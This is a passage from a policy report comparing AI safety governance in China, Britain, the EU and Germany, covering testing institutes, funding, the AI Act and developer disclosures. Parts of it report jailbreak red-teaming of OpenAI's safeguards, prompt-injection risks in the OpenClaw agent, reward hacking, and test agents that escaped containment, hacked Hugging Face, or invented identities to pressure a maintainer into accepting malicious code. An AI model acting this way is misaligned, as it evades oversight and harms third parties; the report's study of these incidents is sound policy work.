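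The regulator's concerns may be changing. AI Safety in China reported in September 2026 that the regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks from AI. If the tests that companies must pass come to cover these risks, the 2026 framework will have mattered far more than its predecessors.

### Ethics committees

An April 2026 rule on ethics committees could bring safety questions into a project before there is a finished product to test. A committee can object while researchers are still choosing data and goals, when a change takes much less work than retraining the model.

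Ethics review in China has dealt with severe risks before. In 2021 the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times, and Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that produced them. The government's 2023 measures on ethics review used the same procedure for content control and protection from physical harm. They required outside experts to re-examine certain AI projects, including systems able to mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting people's safety or health.

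A committee's independence depends on that of its members. Employees who review their own company's flagship model will find it hard to recommend a delay, particularly if a rival is about to release a similar model. Universities have less money at stake in any single model, but they train few of the models that could do the most damage.

### CAICT's voluntary tests

In February 2026, CAICT announced that it would test for dangers that the registration system does not cover. Its "AI Safety Benchmark 2.0" added three groups of tests to the existing ones on content, hostile inputs and applications. The first group covers frontier risks: deception, loss of control, model self-awareness, and misuse in dangerous fields. The second covers use in sectors such as energy, finance and transport, and the third covers agents.

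The announced programme for the first half of 2026 included only some of these tests. In early results, agents that run on personal devices seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is roughly what one would expect from companies that had spent several years preparing for content inspections. It may also be harder to teach agents to refuse harmful tasks than to avoid harmful content, since an action such as deleting files can be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another.

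*AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. But the think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

CAICT has usually published its results without naming the companies. That probably makes companies more willing to take part, and a company can use its own result to fix its model. But customers cannot identify and avoid the worst performer, and a company with a poor score has less reason to act quickly.

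### ByteDance and the companies' own teams

If Cohen and Levinthal's theory applies here, companies with their own safety researchers should be quicker to use outside findings. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, became a useful case in October 2026, when its AI research unit, Seed, created a department for alignment and preparedness. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reports that the state-backed newspaper The Paper called it the first standalone safety department at a Chinese frontier laboratory.

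The plans extend to severe risks. An internal email that The Paper obtained and the outlet's other reporting describe work on agents and on the dangers of advanced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, as well as a promise to cooperate with outside testers. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed wanted to hire ten researchers and give them computing resources comparable to those of its model-building teams. Seed's recruitment notice described safety as a core capability that would determine whether models could be deployed at scale. ByteDance therefore sees a commercial reason for the work, which makes the department more likely to survive a change in political priorities.

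Ten people are few for so many subjects, and the announcement is too recent to have produced results. Some of the jobs are in San Jose, California, so ByteDance can recruit people with American experience without persuading them to move to China. Their knowledge would then spread within the company, much as Lundvall and Rikap's work on corporate networks would suggest.

ByteDance had already formed another department with "safety" in its description. In August, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a top-level unit that finds, cleans and checks data for the company's models. Its head was a former TikTok executive who had overseen platform responsibility. If Seed's researchers recommended data filtering, this unit would presumably have to do it.

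Other Chinese developers do safety work without a separate department. AI Safety in China has described how DeepSeek tries to stop its agents from "reward hacking", or exploiting loopholes to score well in training without doing the task properly. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training data in the same month that ByteDance announced its team. So the lack of a department is weak evidence that a company has no safety researchers, and a low rate of public disclosure is similarly weak evidence that it runs no tests.

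Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* nonetheless found, after conversations in China, that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority in its own right. Several people also told Asia Society that American restrictions on advanced chips can make Chinese AI less safe. This is plausible, since a company short of computing power may cut safety tests before it cuts training, but the argument is also convenient for anyone who wants the restrictions lifted. ByteDance's promise of computing time for its safety team suggests that how managers allocate computing power matters as well as how much the company has.

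### Is there room for independent researchers?

American nonprofits such as METR can examine AI models without selling any. In a 5 October 2026 essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino argued that few people in China could make a career of such work. According to EconoTimes, he thinks that independent safety researchers there have "basically no money" because philanthropy and full-time posts are scarce, and that the rules on nonprofits favor established institutions. Commercial safety firms are an alternative, but they need paying customers.

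Corvino's argument is strongest on foreign funding. Under China's law on overseas nonprofits, a foreign organisation must either register an office in the country or file its temporary activities through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary project must go through the partner's bank account. An American foundation that wanted to fund a small testing group in Beijing could not send it a grant directly, as it could to one in Berkeley. A university with an international office can handle the paperwork much more easily than three researchers working on their own.

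Domestic charity is substantial. One estimate put donations to Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies at 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. If 0.1% of that research money went to AI safety, the field would receive 14.6 million yuan, or about $2 million. The statistics don't show how much it actually receives. Companies gave more than three-quarters of the total, and a technology company may not want to fund researchers who might embarrass it or its partners.

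China also amended its Charity Law in 2023 to state that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. This would hinder a charity that wanted to measure political censorship by chatbots. It should be much less of an obstacle to research on AI-assisted pandemics, a danger that officials have raised.

Concordia AI is a counterexample to a strong version of Corvino's argument. It is based in Beijing, belongs to neither a university nor a ministry, and publishes risk ratings of leading models, including Chinese ones. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control was stagnating. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* draws on the knowledge of Concordia's staff to compare Chinese and American safeguards. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia delegation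 briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October. Earlier in the year, Concordia was preparing to hire seven people.

So the law leaves some room for an organisation that works outside the state. But Concordia is a social enterprise that cooperates closely with Tsinghua and other established institutions, and it launched the latest version of its ratings at the Shanghai conference that Xi attended. A group with fewer connections, or one that wanted to criticise the government's own use of AI, might fare much worse. It is also impossible to tell from one successful organisation how many others never started.

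Corvino may also blame the law too much. Independent safety research in the United States depends heavily on a few rich donors who care about it, and China may simply lack such people. Comparing AI safety with other causes would help separate the two explanations. If Chinese environmental groups have paid for technical research under the same laws, a lack of interested donors becomes the more likely reason for the shortage in AI safety.

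Kimi K3.1 Pro has open weights, so a small Chinese team can study it without Moonshot's permission. This makes the shortage of money more frustrating, because the team still has to pay for computing power and for staff who could earn far more by improving the model.

### State direction, divided ministries and growth

A government that can direct universities, laboratories and companies should be able to spread a safety practice quickly. The response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular in China in early 2026, offers some support for this. Because the agent could act on a user's behalf, hidden instructions on a web page might cause it to leak the user's data.

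| When, in 2026 | Who | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Industry ministry's vulnerability database | Warned of high security risks in some versions |
| Mid-March | National computer emergency response team | Warned of hidden instructions, malicious plug-ins and known flaws |
| About a week later | Ministry of State Security | Issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after OpenClaw's mascot |
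| By April | TC260 | Drafted a guide covering everything from installation to removal |
| By April | Industry alliance | Collected good practices from cloud providers and tested their security |

Tsinghua and the financial technology company Ant Group produced a security framework together. Staff from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch. In this case, universities, a company and a ministry academy all worked on a practical problem within a couple of months, and officials could concentrate on a small number of cloud providers.

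The speed is impressive, but the table also shows five bodies issuing advice on one program. Some have different jobs, so a degree of overlap is reasonable. Responsibility for frontier models is less clearly divided. The Cyberspace Administration, the science ministry and the industry ministry have all shaped AI regulation, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, has become more involved. The long contest over the national safety institute suggests that central direction does not stop Chinese institutions from competing for a role.

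Instructions from the party leadership can also lose substance as lower bodies carry them out. At a study session on AI in April 2025, the Politburo, the party's leading body, warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. A key standards body later issued guidelines for AI emergencies, but they mention frontier risks only briefly, according to an issue of AI Safety in China from that period. The same issue reports that China's revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI that adds no legal requirements. Two groups of legal scholars have proposed that a general AI law should cover extreme risks. The government has not committed to passing such a law, and according to Geopolitechs, these academic debates have had little effect on policy.

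Economic growth is the most likely reason for this caution. Singer and colleagues note that the final version of the 2023 rule on generative AI was less restrictive than the draft, as the government tried to revive the economy after its Covid lockdowns. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Xi and the premier, Li Qiang, both met the company's founder, and the leadership pressed for AI to spread quickly through the economy. Officials who delayed a leading model over a risk that might never occur would be working against that priority.

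The industry alliance offers companies an easier way to act. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed its general safety commitments, which resemble those that developers had agreed internationally. Its commitments on agents received another thirteen signatures in February 2026. Ergas's account of diffusion-oriented policy would suggest a similar result, with many companies adopting a practice in a weak form. If Asia Society is right that the leading laboratories see safety as compliance, they will do thoroughly what the regulator inspects, and any other safety work will depend on each company's convictions and commercial interests.

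Singer and colleagues expect that a major accident could quickly turn the leadership's attention back from innovation to risk. China has the staff, committees and testing procedures to act fast if that happens. OpenClaw gave it practice, but on an easier problem than an accident involving an open-weight model would be. OpenClaw's users could install a patch or remove the program, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

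## Paired case study: the United Kingdom and the European Union

The Chinese government can put pressure on DeepSeek or ByteDance because they are based in China. Most of the developers that matter to Britain and the European Union are based in California. Both have strong universities but few frontier developers of their own, so they need other ways to influence how companies make AI models safer. Britain has assembled a team of experts that companies might want to work with. The EU has passed a law and can exclude violators from its market of about 450 million people.

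### A research team inside the civil service

The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has more than 100 technical staff, according to its website. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026 but did not give a period for spending it. If the institute spread the money over three years from April 2027, its budget would rise to £100 million a year. Its American counterpart, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

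Government salaries make it hard for any state body to hire people with experience of frontier AI. The institute gets round the usual civil service scale by adding a "technical allowance" to a specialist's base salary. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Next-generation Agentic Controls and Forensics* lists a base of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 at the top grade, for a total of £145,000. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension. This is very good pay for a British civil servant, but some staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

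The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, although some security clearances require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, is an American who joined after Harvard.

The AI Security Institute may find it harder to keep people than to hire them. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. In May 2026 an interim director from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, led the institute. By November it had two new directors, whose names appear on de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Some turnover helps to spread safety practices, but the institute also loses people who know the companies well.

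The institute also supports academics. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. The institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million, offers up to £1 million per project. Its funders include Anthropic. Both schemes are small compared with the £9.2 billion that DSIT expected UKRI, Britain's main research funder, to spend in 2026–27. Academics can also use Inspect, the institute's free evaluation software, without applying.

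### Fixes to ChatGPT

The institute's work with OpenAI in 2025 is a good example of a state tester changing a released product. In May the institute began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access the testers had. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that testing could continue.

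The testers were looking for "universal jailbreaks", each of which works on many different forbidden requests. The two teams met about once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. They produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's code, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or training its classifiers further. For example, the testers found settings that let harmful material enter or leave the system unchecked, and OpenAI corrected them.

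Towards the end, the testers still found universal jailbreaks, but needed sophisticated methods and triggered many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

This account comes from OpenAI, which benefits from telling it, though the company reports that the institute also thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI did not give attack success rates from before and after the work, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Its other testers, who spent more than 5,000 hours on the biological safeguards, might have found some of the same flaws. Even so, reports from a government body led to specific repairs in a product that millions of people use.

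The institute worked directly with the engineers, so it did not have to publish its findings and wait for somebody to notice. The prediction that outside practices reach products slowly is based on the assumption that outsiders have to do both. The institute has similar arrangements with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that testers received prototypes of safeguards before the company deployed them, along with unprotected versions of its models.

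Davies's team still found weaknesses after the repairs. In spring 2026 it needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The Star reports that the institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. Its testers are much more skilled than most criminals, so the same work might take somebody else weeks, but developers evidently cannot rely on one round of testing.

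### When a company declines

The AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Companies can therefore decline to take part, and several have.

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without letting the institute test it first, as Time magazine later confirmed. In an open letter that August, British lawmakers criticized the company's delay in publishing safety information. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes the company's reply that its models undergo checks by the institute and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The company did not mention that the institute had received the model late.

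The company did provide Gemini 3 before release, according to a question to ministers reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The questioner asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it tests. The public therefore often cannot tell whether a company has refused, which removes one of the few penalties for refusing.

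In April 2026, Anthropic gave the institute a preview of its hacking-capable model Mythos, making it the only government body outside the United States with access. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But in September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, although comparable American organisations did get it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Next Web calls this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* limits the claim to Anthropic's models, which is more accurate given what happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

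The government responded mildly, saying that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and pointing out that OpenAI had just let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. The government could not have fined Anthropic or delayed the launch. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute in this position "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought that any British strategy relying on the institute for more than another two years was unserious, because the US government increasingly treats its country's lead in AI as a security asset.

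McBride's explanation soon looked more plausible. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that neither company would give the institute its new models. On 12 October, Narayan said that early access would continue. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) attributes the interruption to a hold by the White House. The same day, the Cabinet Office's announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), credited the renewed testing to work with both the developers and the US government.

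So the institute needs the US government's tolerance as well as a company's consent. Earlier, in July, Liam Byrne, the chair of a parliamentary committee, said the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models (Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026)). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that America's early government previews and export controls are turning access to AI models into a national security matter.

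The institute can still test open-weight models. In 2025 a minister told it to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", according to *Letter AI Security Institute*. It has since estimated that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. So even if the institute never receives a closed model, it can study similar abilities in an open-weight model about half a year later. But it learns nothing about the closed model's safeguards this way, and it is too late to improve them before launch.

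### Google DeepMind and ARIA

Google DeepMind began as a London start-up in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Since 2022, buyers of British AI companies have had to notify the government in advance, and ministers could now block a similar sale on security grounds.

American ownership makes little difference to day-to-day research. DeepMind's staff live in London, some also work at British universities, and the institute has recruited some of the company's senior people. In December 2025 the two organisations signed a new research agreement. They planned to study how to monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and how chatbots affect people's emotions. Company researchers had published very little on chatbots' emotional effects, so the agreement may fill a gap.

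Ownership matters more when Google decides whether to release a model, because Google is an American company bound by American law. If the US government placed the same export controls on Google that it briefly placed on Anthropic, British engineers in London might lose access to a model they had helped train. Because DeepMind has offices and staff in Britain, Parliament could also regulate it, but Google could move sensitive work elsewhere.

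Narayan told Byrne's committee that the British government was not trying to spend large amounts of public money on a frontier language model. It prefers to support chip design, drug discovery and other fields in which foreign countries might come to need British technology. This may be a sensible use of limited money, but it means the models the institute tests will continue to come mostly from American and Chinese companies.

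The government also relies on those companies for help. The October 2026 plan includes a £100 million laboratory to detect biological threats with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than three times the institute's planned annual budget. The credits go to a different organisation, but ministers might still hesitate to criticise companies that are giving them so much.

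Another British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds safety research that does not depend on early access to anyone's model. Parliament set it up to fund ambitious research that may well fail. DSIT planned to raise ARIA's budget from £184 million in 2025–26 to £400 million in 2029–30, although AI safety is only one of the agency's subjects. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 and aims to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do.

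Suppose that an AI system controls part of an electricity grid. Researchers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen, such as a line carrying too much current. The AI system must then submit each plan with a proof that the plan keeps the grid within those limits. A much simpler program checks the proof and blocks the plan if the proof fails, so nobody has to trust the AI system or understand how it works.

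The guarantee depends on how accurately the mathematical model describes the real world. Engineers can describe a power grid quite well, but nobody knows how to describe every way a conversation with a chatbot could harm someone. The method might therefore spread among companies that run power stations or factories while doing little for general-purpose chatbots. Developers would also need a reason to accept the extra cost, and ARIA can fund research but cannot require anyone to use it.

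### The AI Act and its code of practice

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

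These duties are vague, so independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, helped lead the work. The code therefore gives academic safety researchers a direct way to influence companies' obligations. Its safety chapter covers loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign must write a framework for handling these risks and must normally let qualified outsiders test their models. They must also give the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time a model goes on sale.

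Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. But a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and convince the AI Office in some other way that it does. Companies face no similar pressure to sign the British institute's agreements, because those that decline do not have to demonstrate compliance another way.

The Commission, through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can ask a developer for documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it from the market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company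 with a turnover of €40 billion could pay €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times the maximum for a violation of California's law. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access.

These powers have gaps. Models that were on sale before August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027. A developer can also avoid most of the rules for a particular model by not offering it in the EU, which is a reasonable choice for a model like Mythos that only a small group of partners may use.

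The AI Office also has a lot of work for the size of its staff. In 2025 it had more than 125 people, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as engineers. Iyer points out that the office has responsibilities across the AI market, while the British institute can devote itself to severe risks. The Commission has tried to buy in some expertise, including through a tender of about €9 million for technical help with AI safety.

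Critics of the Act fear that companies will keep their best models out of Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU relative to the United States, and 7% in Britain. For Meta, the figures were about 26% and 15%. Britain has no equivalent of the Act but still had delays, so data protection rules or commercial priorities probably cause many of them. So far the delays seem to have done Europe some harm, though not much. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-rated model in the world, but European software developers could build applications with it as soon as Americans could.

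### Escaped test agents and the research exemption

The first important cases under the new powers may concern models that escaped during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during tests meant to be closed. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

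Some lawyers think the Act does not apply to these incidents. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. A broad reading of this exclusion would leave the Commission with no authority over a stage when developers often run their models with safeguards switched off.

There are good arguments against applying the exclusion. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which seems to describe an attack on a real company's computers. The companies could reply that the Act uses this phrase for trials deliberately run outside a laboratory, whereas they meant their agents to stay inside. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks that arise from a model's development, which makes little sense if development is outside the Commission's authority. And if any of the agents ran on a model that was already on sale, the exclusion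 may not apply to that model.

A broad exclusion would give developers a reason to do their riskiest tests before release. If the exclusion is narrow, they may test less, or disclose less about what went wrong, since OpenAI and Anthropic drew attention to themselves by disclosing these incidents. The Commission could make companies less likely to withhold such information by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a smaller fine.

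Government testers can make the same mistakes. In July 2026 an agent that the British institute was evaluating tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that the institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. The institute discovered the problem, published an account and changed its testing practices. Rules for safe testing should therefore cover public bodies as well as companies.

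### European research money and the "European paradox"

The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, is designed to spread its money widely. A typical joint project needs organisations in at least three countries, and part of the budget is reserved for countries with weaker research systems. The European Research Council is an important exception, because it chooses proposals on scientific quality alone. In AI safety, the EU has funded ELSA, a network for secure and safe AI that connects universities, research centres and companies in many countries.

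A small university can learn a great deal from a project with better-known partners, and its researchers may later advise their own government or help enforce the AI Act. But dividing a grant among many institutions makes it harder for any of them to pay for the computing power needed for research on large models. The Commission aims to sign grants within eight months of the application deadline, and by then a frontier developer may have replaced the model the applicants wanted to study.

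Britain takes part in Horizon Europe although it has left the EU, so British and EU safety researchers can work on the same projects while their governments regulate AI differently. This makes the two cases less independent than they appear. DSIT set aside £2.1 billion for EU programmes in 2026–27, including Horizon Europe and the Earth-observation programme Copernicus. That total is 35 times the AI Security Institute's planned budget for the year.

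In 1995 the European Commission described what became known as the "European paradox", in which Europe produced excellent science but turned too little of it into successful products. Giovanni Dosi, Patrick Llerena and Mauro Sylos Labini (2006) rejected this diagnosis in *The relationships between science, technologies and their industrial exploitation*. They argued that European researchers published many papers but fewer of the most influential ones than American researchers did, and that European companies were weak in new technologies such as computing. If so, better links between universities and companies would not be enough. They wanted policymakers to focus less on networks and more on first-class research and strong companies.

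The publication counts for AI safety partly support them. German safety articles are less likely than American ones to be highly cited, and Bosch is the only European company among the leading publishers. But British articles are highly cited almost as often as American ones, and the counts leave out most EU countries.

But weak European companies matter less for safety practices than for ordinary inventions. France would lose most of the profit from a better battery if a French laboratory invented it and only Chinese companies made it, but a better safeguard from the same laboratory would make people in France safer even if the developers using it were American and Chinese. Chinese guidance recommends data filtering, for instance, and the Oxford and London researchers who worked on the method did not need a British frontier developer for that to happen. The success of European safety research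 should therefore depend on whether developers anywhere adopt it. However, European researchers have fewer chances to test their ideas on frontier models or to explain them to the engineers who would use them.

### Germany designs an institute

On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to create an AI safety and security institute. Germany already had the AI Act and national authorities to enforce parts of it, so the decision suggests that the government thought legal powers were not enough. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a body that will study frontier models and advise the government but will not regulate. Its planners based it partly on the British institute.

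The institute's mandate is still unsettled. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, but officials later spoke of a broader institute that would also study the opportunities of AI and share security findings with companies and civil society. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, wants it to concentrate on threats from frontier models to national security and technological independence. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, health care and policing as well. A narrow mandate would make it easier for a small staff to develop expertise, while a broad one would address harms many Germans already experience but might leave too few people to examine any single danger well.

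For now the institute is a "virtual" organisation that borrows staff and facilities from two agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security handles security, and the Federal Network Agency handles safety. German, like Chinese, commonly uses one word for both, which makes the division slightly awkward. The arrangement let work begin by early August, but both agencies are also regulators. Industry groups want a clearer separation between testing and regulation because developers may be reluctant to show a weakness to testers whose colleagues could penalise them.

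Pralle and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, highlight the option of making the permanent institute a limited company owned by the federal government. A company could hire and buy equipment more flexibly than a ministry can, but it might still be limited in what it could pay. German budget rules generally stop publicly funded bodies from paying employees more than comparable federal staff. Parliament had to loosen those rules in 2023 for SPRIND, a federal innovation agency that is also a limited company. Germany could instead leave the institute inside a ministry and change how the ministry pays specialists, as Britain does with its technical allowance.

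Four cities want to host the institute. Wählisch summarises their cases:

| City | Main attraction |
|---|---|
| Berlin | Closeness to federal ministries |
| Munich | Technology companies and researchers |
| Darmstadt | Engineering and cybersecurity expertise |
| Saarbrücken | A strong group of AI and computer science institutions |

Lundvall's work on learning through repeated contact would suggest choosing the city based on whom the staff most need to meet. An institute that mainly advises ministers belongs in Berlin, while one that mainly does research might find better colleagues in the other cities. Britain did not face this choice because the ministries, Google DeepMind and several leading universities are all in or near London.

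Wählisch thinks it is more important to decide what happens after the institute finds something alarming. The German government has yet to say who could then order a developer to act, or when the institute should inform the AI Office or the public. If Germany settled these procedures in advance, a finding by its institute could lead to an order under the AI Act, whereas the British institute has no comparable route.

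### Does the contrast still hold?

Britain is usually described as having expertise without compulsion, and the EU as having compulsion with less expertise. That is still a fair description of the two central bodies:

| | AI Security Institute | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 staff of all kinds in 2025 |
| A model before release | Can test it if the developer agrees | Receives a safety report by release if the developer has signed the code |
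| A model on sale | Can test what customers can use, or more by agreement | Can demand access and fine a developer that refuses |
| A dangerous model | Can warn the developer and ministers | Can restrict or withdraw it |

But both sides are trying to acquire what they lack. The British government said in October 2026 that it would consider using a cybersecurity bill to deal with AI incidents and near misses, including cases of AI systems escaping human control. A duty to report incidents would be a modest start, since it would not give the institute any right to test. Britain would also find it harder than the EU to impose such a right, because its population is less than a sixth of the EU's and a developer would lose less by leaving its market.

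In the EU, the expertise is growing outside the AI Office. Besides Germany's institute, the Commission has a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert it to a dangerous model. The Act also lets the Commission appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. The AI Office therefore doesn't have to employ everyone it needs, but it still needs to know enough to choose good experts and understand their findings, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory would suggest.

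Neither approach guarantees access to the most sensitive American models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, but neither it nor the British institute got Mythos 5.1 before launch. ENISA's experience suggests that European bodies will often have to negotiate for models that companies do not sell widely. It is not a test of the Act, because ENISA has none of the AI Office's powers over developers.

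Britain has the better record so far, because its testers have helped to improve the safeguards of a widely used product. The Commission's enforcement powers were only four months old in early December 2026, so it is too early to expect a similar example there. The British approach also gives ministers in-house experts, who can help them understand a danger before they have a law to deal with it. In November the institute's directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and may not be adequate for much more capable systems. He cited their letter before a parliamentary committee the next day, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports.

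Expertise works best with companies that want to fix their products, so compulsion is most useful against the rest. If British testers found a serious flaw and the developer ignored it, the AI Office might be able to order a repair, and other countries could benefit if the developer changed the model everywhere. But the AI Office would first have to learn of the flaw. The institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, partly because companies would be less willing to cooperate if it shared more widely.

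## Company disclosures and model tests: what reaches released systems

People outside the British institute and its partners have to judge released models by what developers publish and what other testers find. The two may not match, because a developer may test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a long safety document about a model whose safeguards fail easily.

### Safety results for 857 Chinese models

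In October 2026 the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed safety disclosures for 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%. Only nine models (1.1%) had such a result at launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure at all. For the remaining 13, the developer had presumably published something about safety, but no result for that model.

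These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a model. The nine companies released an average of 95 models each, so the total almost certainly includes many small or specialised models and minor variants. A compressed copy of an existing model may not need its own test of whether it can help with biological weapons. The count also starts in 2021, before ChatGPT, when few developers tested for severe risks.

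If only 100 of the 857 were major models and all 31 published results belonged to them, the disclosure rate would be 31%, almost nine times the headline figure. But at most nine of those 100 models would have had a published result at launch, so the finding that Chinese companies rarely publish results in time for the release would still hold.

Counting companies instead of models gives a different result. Five out of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations, according to the podcast Cognitive Revolution, whose host, Nathan Labenz, spent two weeks in China in July 2026. Both figures can be right, because a company can publish results for one model and not for dozens of others.

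SemiAnalysis also could not count private tests, including the assessments that Chinese companies give to officials when they register a chatbot. Even published results can be impossible to match to a model. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT released results in July 2025 for two DeepSeek models, nine of Alibaba's Qwen models and four of Z.AI's GLM models. It rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, but kept most of the detailed results anonymous.

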